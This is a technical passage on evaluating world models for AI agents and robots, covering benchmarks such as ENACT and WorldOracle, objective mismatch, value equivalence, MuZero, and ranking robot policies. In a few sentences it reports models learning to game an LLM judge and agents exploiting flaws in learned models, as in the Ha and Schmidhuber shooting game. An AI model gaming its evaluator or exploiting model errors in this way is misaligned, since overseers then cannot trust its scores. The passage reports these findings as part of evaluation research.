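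The score can be misleading. In TextCraft, a crafting game, PatchWorld-Simple scored 0.15 after five steps and WorldCoder scored 0.82. But when Bai and colleagues let an agent use each model to compare possible actions one step ahead, the agent completed 95.8% of the tasks with PatchWorld-Simple and 67.7% with WorldCoder, compared with 93.8% without a world model. To choose well, the agent needs predictions that differ between good and bad actions. Text that stays the same whatever the agent does can raise token F1 without helping the agent choose.

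### Putting recorded steps back in order

Another way to avoid scoring generated text or images is to ask the model to put existing ones in order. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on recordings of a simulated robot doing 29 household activities. In the forward task, the model sees the first image and the correct list of actions, and has to put the later images in order. An "action" is a change in the scene, such as the fridge opening. In the inverse task, the model sees the images in the correct order and has to put the actions in order.

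The benchmark has 8,972 questions, each built from 3 to 10 images. Some questions have more than one possible order, so a program accepts any answer that fits the given information. The main score, pairwise accuracy, is the share of neighbouring steps that fit.

| Who answered | Forward, 3 images | Forward, 10 images | Inverse, 3 images | Inverse, 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 46.9% | 86.3% | 55.3% |
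| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 37.0% | 87.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.7% | 20.2% | 73.3% | 28.5% |
| People | 93.6% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Part of the drop in scores is due to the format. With three images, the first is given and the other two can be ordered in only two ways, so a guess is right half the time. With ten images, the other nine can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The human scores are therefore the more useful comparison, because people faced the same increase in difficulty and stayed at about 95%.

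The result doesn't seem to depend on the simulator's graphics. Wang and colleagues also wrote 960 questions from real videos of a kitchen, a dinner table and a workspace, and tested InternVL3.5, an open model, on them. Its forward accuracy fell from 80.0% to 25.7%, similar to the fall from 75.8% to 25.2% in simulation. It got none of the ten-image sequences completely right in the forward task on the real videos.

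*ENACT* tests whether a model can follow a long series of changes, but it isn't a rollout test. The model is given all the real images, so it never has to predict one or continue from its own output. The low scores can't come from errors feeding back into later inputs. In the forward task, a model might also get some pairs right by placing similar images next to each other, without using the actions. All the models in the table date from 2025, so the gap to human performance may be much smaller now.

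### Real robots, including their failures

The largest of these tests on physical robots is *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which collected 335 recordings with two kinds of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G2 and YAM, and with human hands. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. In 275 of the recordings, a person controlled the robot or did the task by hand. These recordings last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, of which about 40% fail. In the other 60, which are much shorter, a learned policy controlled the AgiBot G2.

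The recordings include failed attempts because a model that has mostly seen successful grasps may predict success whenever a gripper closes near an object. Such a model would be right every time on recordings of successful attempts only, but about 60% of the time if 40% of attempts fail.

Each model receives the first real image and all the recorded actions, and generates the whole video without seeing another real frame. The benchmark then compares this video with the recording on four metrics, each scaled from 0 to 100:

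- **Physical state correctness** checks the result of each attempt. GPT-5.5 writes short statements about the real final frame, such as "The banana is on the table", and later judges whether the predicted frame satisfies them.
- **Interaction spatial alignment** measures whether the arms or hands and the objects are in the right places throughout the video.
- **Key interaction area fidelity** compares the appearance of those regions and ignores the background.
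- **Multi-view action coherence** checks the position of the robot's arms from three cameras, for models that generate all three views.

The researchers tested seven models, five of which ran on the robots. The table shows the scores of these five on the AgiBot recordings with a human operator. Before scoring them, the researchers trained them further on 1,779 other AgiBot recordings of the same four tasks. The combined score is the average of the first three metrics.

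| Model | Physical state, first 30 s | Physical state, full | Alignment, first 30 s | Alignment, full | Combined, first 30 s | Combined, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |

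GE-Sim 2.0 was clearly the best at both lengths, but the order of the others changed. Cosmos 3 had the second-highest combined score over 30 seconds and the lowest over the full recording. IRASim went from last to second. A developer choosing between these two after a 30-second test would pick the one that scored worse over two minutes.

The later predictions were worse than the full scores suggest, because those scores include the first 30 seconds. If every second counts equally, alignment after the first 30 seconds averaged about 11 for Cosmos 3, 32 for IRASim and 71 for GE-Sim 2.0. A replay of this length measures how fast errors actually grow, rather than the theoretical limit given by the error bound discussed earlier.

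#### The arm is right and the object is wrong

Alignment was much better for arms than for objects. In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot recordings, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arms and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The same gap appeared for every model, with both robots and with human hands. The overall alignment scores of 54.0 and 67.4 are the averages of each pair, so they make the object predictions look better than they were.

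This is probably because the actions specify almost directly where the arms will go. To predict an object's motion, the model also has to predict whether the gripper touches the object, how firmly it holds it and what happens when it lets go. In one recording of the fruit task, the real gripper closes on nothing, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit. The arm is in the right place in both videos, but from then on the fruit is in the gripper in the generated video and still on the table in the real one.

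The model also makes the opposite error. In one example, it leaves a drawer open that the real robot closed. Alignment around that moment is 80.8, and physical state correctness is 0. In a towel example, the model correctly predicts that the gripper holds the yellow towel but shows the arm and towel moving along the wrong path, so physical state correctness is 100 and alignment is 9.7. These are single cases, and the averages don't show how often a model predicts a success that didn't happen or misses one that did. Anyone using the model to estimate a robot's success rate needs to know both.

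The 60 recordings in which a learned policy controlled the robot show a similar split. IRASim scored 62.2 for physical state correctness and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0, but each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the two were practically level. GE-Sim 2.0 scored much higher for alignment, at 78.7 compared with 51.6. It receives its commands as maps that mark the gripper's position in the image, which may explain why it places the arm more accurately. Duan and colleagues caution that the models also differ in training data, memory and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

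GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage on the AgiBot G2, because its underlying network had trained on an earlier robot from the same family. Its combined lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds fell from 19.9 points on the G2 to 6.6 on YAM. Over the full YAM recordings, Cosmos 3 beat it on physical state correctness by 62.9 to 49.4. The models for YAM had trained on public data from different scenes and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the robot.

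### An automated judge

GPT-5.5 writes the statements about the real frames and judges the predicted frames. Duan and colleagues checked that it accepted all the statements when given the real frames, and people confirmed that the statements were correct. In a separate study, 119 participants compared pairs of predictions with the real video, and their choices agreed with the four metrics 88% to 93% of the time.

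The check on real frames can't show whether the judge is too lenient, because a judge that accepted everything would also pass. In a more informative experiment, the researchers took 40 changes of state and replaced the correct frame with the final frame of the previous attempt, which should no longer fit the new statement. Physical state correctness fell by 67.9% on average, so the judge still accepted the statement in roughly a third of cases, either by mistake or because the statement happened to be true of both frames.

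The statements also cover objects that nobody has moved. Suppose there are four pieces of fruit on a table and the robot puts one in a basket. A model that predicts no change satisfies three of the four statements and scores 75 for that attempt. This may be why one of the human-hand models, JointControlVideo, kept a physical state score of about 56 over two minutes while its alignment fell from 57.2 to 23.8 and its fidelity from 20.5 to 8.1. Scoring only the statements whose truth has changed since the last attempt would remove most of the points a model gets for unmoved objects, and the no-change baseline described earlier would show how many points that is.

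A language-model judge is a poor choice for the final test if its verdicts were also used to train the model, because the model may have learned to game it. In text environments, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that a model could game such a judge more easily than a reward based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

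There are also only four tasks, with at most 25 recordings of each per robot and type of control. The researchers chose tasks whose results are easy to see, and even coloured the water. That makes the judge more reliable but excludes results that are hard to see on camera, such as whether a screw is tight.

### One early slip

A two-minute replay without corrections can make a model look worse than it is at predicting single attempts. Suppose a recording has ten attempts, and the model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time when it starts from the correct scene. If one mistake spoils every later attempt, the model gets only 59% of them right on average. Real mistakes are often less damaging, since a fruit in the wrong place doesn't affect a later attempt with another fruit.

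Whether the lower figure is the fair one depends on how the model is used. A developer who wants two minutes of simulated experience needs the whole rollout to be right, so an early mistake should count every time it causes another. Accuracy on single attempts matters more for a planner that predicts a few seconds ahead and then checks the real camera. A tester can measure both by running the model a second time and giving it the real frame at the start of each attempt. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy the model loses by continuing from its own predictions.

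In open-loop replay, the robot also cannot react to what happens. After a real failure, a person or a policy usually tries again, and the recorded actions include that second try. If the model wrongly predicts that the first grasp succeeds, the arm still goes back to the table for a fruit that is already in its gripper. The model then has to predict the result of actions that do not fit the scene it has predicted, and its training data may contain nothing similar.

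### When the real world doesn't repeat itself

All these comparisons treat the recording as the one correct outcome. That is reasonable in a text game with fixed rules, because the tester can reload the game and the same actions will have the same effects. On a real table, a robot's gripper may drop a fruit in one run and hold it in the next, even if the commands are identical.

Suppose a grasp succeeds 70% of the time. A perfect model that samples its outcomes would match a single recording in $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases. A model that always predicts success would match in 70%, although it has learned nothing about when the grasp fails. As with the random walker earlier, comparing one sample with one recording can give the worse model a higher score.

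The remedy is to repeat the actions on the real robot and measure how often the runs agree. If two real runs end the same way only 58% of the time, we shouldn't expect a model that samples its outcomes to match a recording more often than that. These repeats are slow because someone has to put every object back in almost exactly the same place, and small differences in placement add variation. In model-to-real replay, the equivalent check is to record an agent's actions in real play and carry them out a second time. If the second run fails where the first succeeded, the tester can't attribute that failure to the model.

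## Whether better rollouts lead to better decisions

Replay measures how closely a model's predictions match real events, but most developers want a world model to help an agent decide what to do. The agent needs only the predictions that affect its choice. If a robot is choosing how to grip a cup, a model that makes wrong predictions about the curtains may be as useful as a perfect one. This is a serious objection to scoring rollouts by accuracy at any horizon.

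### A worse prediction and a better choice

Suppose a robot has to choose whichever of two ten-step plans will leave it with more battery charge. The table shows the final state of each rollout as two numbers from 0 to 100, the charge followed by the brightness of the room.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Distance from real outcome | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcome | 50, 20 | 60, 80 | | B |
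| Detailed model | 56, 20 | 54, 80 | 6 | A |
| Coarse model | 50, 50 | 60, 50 | 30 | B |

The coarse model's error is five times as large, but the model leads to the better plan because all of its error is in the brightness, which doesn't affect the robot's goal. The detailed model is only slightly wrong about the charge, but this is enough to reverse the ranking of the plans.

### Objective mismatch

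Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. In the usual method, training selects the model parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded transitions most likely, and a planner then selects the actions with the highest predicted reward:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \max_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\right].$$

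The reward $r$ does not appear in the training objective, so training gives no extra weight to the transitions that matter for the task.

The researchers trained 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood score with the reward a planner earned with that model. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that had higher likelihood on expert runs. There was no clear trend when likelihood was calculated on data from the whole range of possible states. Accuracy near the path of a good controller was thus more informative about reward than accuracy everywhere.

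They also took one pole-balancing model and used a search program to adjust only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they show, the original and altered models led to similar plans except at one moment. This shows that a high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

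These experiments measured next-step likelihood, so they are only indirect evidence about rollout scores. A rollout score would detect errors that build up over time, but it can still count irrelevant errors, as in the battery example. In the crafting game described earlier, the world model with the far lower five-step text score led to better play. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

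One remedy is to give more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory. Lambert and colleagues found that this helped when there was little data. But a developer rarely knows the best trajectory in advance. Performance also fell when the training data stayed too close to it, because the planner's actions varied at random and the model was unreliable once they led away from that trajectory.

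### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely what a model needs to get right. Many planning methods estimate how good each state is by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator,

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s, a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right].$$

Here $v$ gives every state a number, such as an estimate of future reward. The operator updates that number by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. A model has its own version, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses predicted rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

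$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

If each plan in the battery example counts as a single action and $v$ is the final charge, then the coarse model is value equivalent to the real world, but the detailed model is not.

The requirement becomes stricter as the sets grow, and for large enough sets, value equivalence is the same as perfect prediction. In the five-room corridor where a blocked move leaves the walker in place, suppose $\Pi$ contains "always go left" and "always go right", and $\mathcal{V}$ contains five functions, each equal to 1 in one room and 0 in the others. The expected value of each function after a move is the probability of reaching its room, so a value-equivalent model must have every transition probability right.

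Training for value equivalence over smaller sets of policies and functions can make better use of a limited model. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model in a restricted class may not be value equivalent, even when the class contains a model that is. They also compared maximum-likelihood and value-equivalent training on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, using data from random actions. Value-equivalent training produced better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also notes that ordinary model learning may put effort into aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

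### Planning without predicting observations

MuZero is the best-known model of this kind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (the expected future reward). The hidden state doesn't have to match the real state or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

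Training rolls the model forward for $K = 5$ steps along recorded actions and minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right]$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The three terms compare the predicted reward, value and policy with the observed reward $u$, a value target $z$ based on real rewards or the game's result, and the policy $\pi$ found by search. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which knew them, in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

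MuZero predicts no frames, so a frame-by-frame replay test can't score it. But its training objective is a multi-step test of its predicted rewards, values and policies. MuZero's success therefore bears on what a rollout score should measure, and doesn't count against testing predictions several steps ahead.

MuZero's success doesn't show how good its learned dynamics are, because its value and policy networks also contribute. In Go, search worked as well with the learned model as with AlphaZero's perfect model, even with 10 seconds of thinking time per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, and the policy network played well with almost no search.

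### New policies and new goals

A value-equivalent model may be wrong about anything outside the chosen sets. If the robot's goal in the battery example changes to reaching the brightest room, the coarse model predicts 50 for both plans, so the robot can't use it to choose between them. The detailed model, which led to the wrong plan before, now leads to the right one.

New policies cause the same difficulty even when the goal stays the same. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real total,

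$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|,$$

averaging over a policy's possible action sequences before taking the absolute difference. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its accuracy fell as the policies became less like the one that had collected its data. This limited how much planning could improve on what the agent already did.

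MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours actions to which the policy network already assigns high probability. The model is more accurate for those actions because they are common in its training data. He and colleagues suggest that the model may mainly help MuZero represent values and policies, rather than find much better behaviour through planning.

### How planning exploits errors

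A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. That prediction may be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its reward. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's reward has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the model will overestimate the chosen plan's reward by about 2.5. With 1,000 plans, it will overestimate by about 3.2. For randomly chosen plans, the average error would be zero in both cases.

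Learning agents can exploit errors in the same way. When Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game, it found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made such flaws harder to exploit. The short branched rollouts described earlier also give agents less opportunity to exploit them.

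The objection to accuracy scores is most convincing when the task is fixed and the agent keeps collecting real data with its current policy. The model then needs to be accurate only where the agent goes, and new data can correct errors that the planner exploits. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) similarly treats the mismatch as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes.

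Broader accuracy matters when developers reuse a model for new goals or can't collect new data before acting on its predictions. It also matters when they use a model to evaluate robot policies, since a new policy may act differently from the policies that produced the training data.

### Ranking robot policies

To check whether a world model can rank policies, testers run several of them in the model and on a real robot. They usually report the correlation between the two sets of scores. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), counts only pairs in the wrong order. If $R_i$ is the real score of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its score in the model,

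$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, |R_i - R_j|\; \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The more two policies differ in quality, the more swapping them adds to this score. A score of 0 means every pair is in the right order.

Bardhan and colleagues compared the original Ctrl-World with their version trained on its own rollouts. They used three robot policies and three tasks, with five real and 11 simulated trials of each policy on each task. They gave each trial partial credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting. Their version had a correlation of 0.822 and an MMRV of 0.006, compared with 0.796 and 0.053 for the original.

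This is weak evidence that the new version ranks policies better. If the correlation covers nine policy-task pairs, a rough 95% interval for 0.822 runs from 0.35 to 0.96, which includes 0.796. In a task with five stages, completing one more stage in one real trial raises a policy's average by 0.04. A random ordering of three policies also has a one in six chance of being correct.

#### When every task looks too easy

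Both versions tended to overestimate how well the policies would do. Such a model can still rank them correctly, as this invented example shows:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average gap | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 30% | 50% | 70% | | | |
| Optimistic model | 70% | 80% | 90% | 30 points | 1.00 | 0 |
| Closer model | 45% | 40% | 70% | 8 points | 0.78 | 0.13 |

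A developer can use the optimistic model to choose the best policy, but would be badly misled about Policy 1 when deciding whether 70% is good enough for release. Real trials can help correct the bias, but only if the bias is similar for the next policy.

#### More tasks, but still three policies

Scardecchia and Yang (2026) ran a larger test in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, with three policies (OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X) on 17 tasks. Each policy attempted each task 30 times in each world model, from 10 starting images. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the attempts succeeded, and the researchers compared the results with published success rates from a real robot.

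The world models generate video by predicting a compressed version of each frame, which a decoder turns into an image. The baseline learned this compression only by reconstructing frames. A second version also learned to make the compressed frames more predictable, and a third also learned to make them show which action had occurred between them. Over the 51 policy-task pairs, the correlation with real success was 0.51 for the baseline, 0.62 for the second version and 0.57 for the third. Neither improvement over the baseline was statistically significant ($p = 0.08$ for the second version and $p = 0.35$ for the third).

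The differences were much clearer when the models generated video with two denoising steps instead of ten, which takes less compute. The baseline's correlation fell to 0.21, while the other two models scored 0.67 and 0.51. The baseline now ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. Yet its correlations across tasks within each policy hardly changed. A model can therefore get worse at comparing policies while still predicting equally well which tasks are hard for each policy, so testers need to report results for both.

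Better images did not necessarily improve the correlation with real success. In one version, the decoder could also copy details from an earlier real frame. Its visual error late in long rollouts, measured by LPIPS, fell from 0.394 to 0.366, but its correlation was 0.49, about the same as the baseline's 0.51. Some of the changed pixels probably had little effect on the policies' actions or the judge's verdicts.

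These results come from one training run of each world model, and the error estimates do not cover variation between runs. The judge was also lenient: on videos of real attempts, it accepted all 24 successes but also six of the 24 failures. This can make a world model look too optimistic even if its video is accurate.

### Choosing among candidate actions

A robot can also use a world model to choose its next move. In *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a general robot policy called π0 proposes five sequences of ten actions. The system adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and the world model predicts the result of each of the 13 options. A separate value model scores how much progress each predicted result shows towards completing the instruction, and the robot carries out the option with the highest score.

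The researchers tested the predictions by scoring real clips and the corresponding imagined ones with the same value model. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.79. The predictions were accurate enough to improve the robot's choices. π0 alone succeeded in 19 of 80 trials with unfamiliar objects. Ranking its five proposals raised this to 34, and adding the simple movements raised it to 53.

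The rise from 19 to 34 is the clearest evidence that ranking helped, since π0 alone in effect picks one of its own proposals at random. Picking at random from all 13 options never succeeded, but that is a weak comparison because eight of them were simple movements that could not complete the task by themselves. Because Cui and colleagues did not repeat the trials with a less accurate world model, the result shows that imperfect rollouts can improve decisions but does not show how much a better rollout score would add.

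Ranking options doesn't require exact predictions, because an error that affects all options equally leaves their order unchanged. But the options must have visibly different results. Predictions one step ahead often looked too similar to rank, so the researchers predicted ten steps ahead. Some rankings still failed because different results looked alike from the single camera view. Others failed because none of the 13 options made progress, which a better world model could not fix.

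### Matching the score to the use

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li and colleagues treat a model's usefulness to an agent as a separate kind of evaluation, alongside single-step accuracy, multi-step consistency and whether agents behave the same way in the model as in the environment it represents. The right measure of usefulness depends on the decision the agent has to make.

For ranking policies, the most direct score is MMRV or another measure of order. It should be computed on more than three policies, none of which the developers used to tune the model. If three policies' scores in the model were unrelated to their real scores, and both sets of scores were normally distributed, the correlation between them would still exceed 0.8 about 20% of the time. Testing the same three policies on more tasks would make each policy's average more precise, but the correlation would still be based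 on only three policies.

Checking a world model's estimate of a success rate requires the average gap between imagined and real rates, along with separate counts of false successes and false failures. The consistency ratio described earlier measures neither. Measuring a real success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence also takes about 100 real trials.

When a world model is used to train an agent, the most relevant score is the agent's performance in the real environment afterwards. Bardhan and colleagues further trained π0 on 50 rollouts from each version of Ctrl-World, then tested it on picking up one of four blocks on a real table. Over 20 trials, average progress was 0.350 before this training, 0.558 with rollouts from the original version and 0.667 with rollouts from the new one. This fits the idea that better rollouts lead to better training, although it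 compares only two world models. During training, developers should also compare the model's predictions with real runs of the latest policy, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors that older data would not reveal.

If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, a model that always predicts success is right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a model can predict rare failures. A tester can instead start rollouts just before known failures, replay the recorded actions and count how many of the failures the model predicts. WorldOracle's recordings of failed attempts are useful for this. To find unknown failures, a tester can search the model for actions that lead to one, then try them on the real system or in a trusted simulator, where a failed attempt does no damage. The search will miss any failure that the model cannot produce, so finding none is not evidence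 that the robot is safe.
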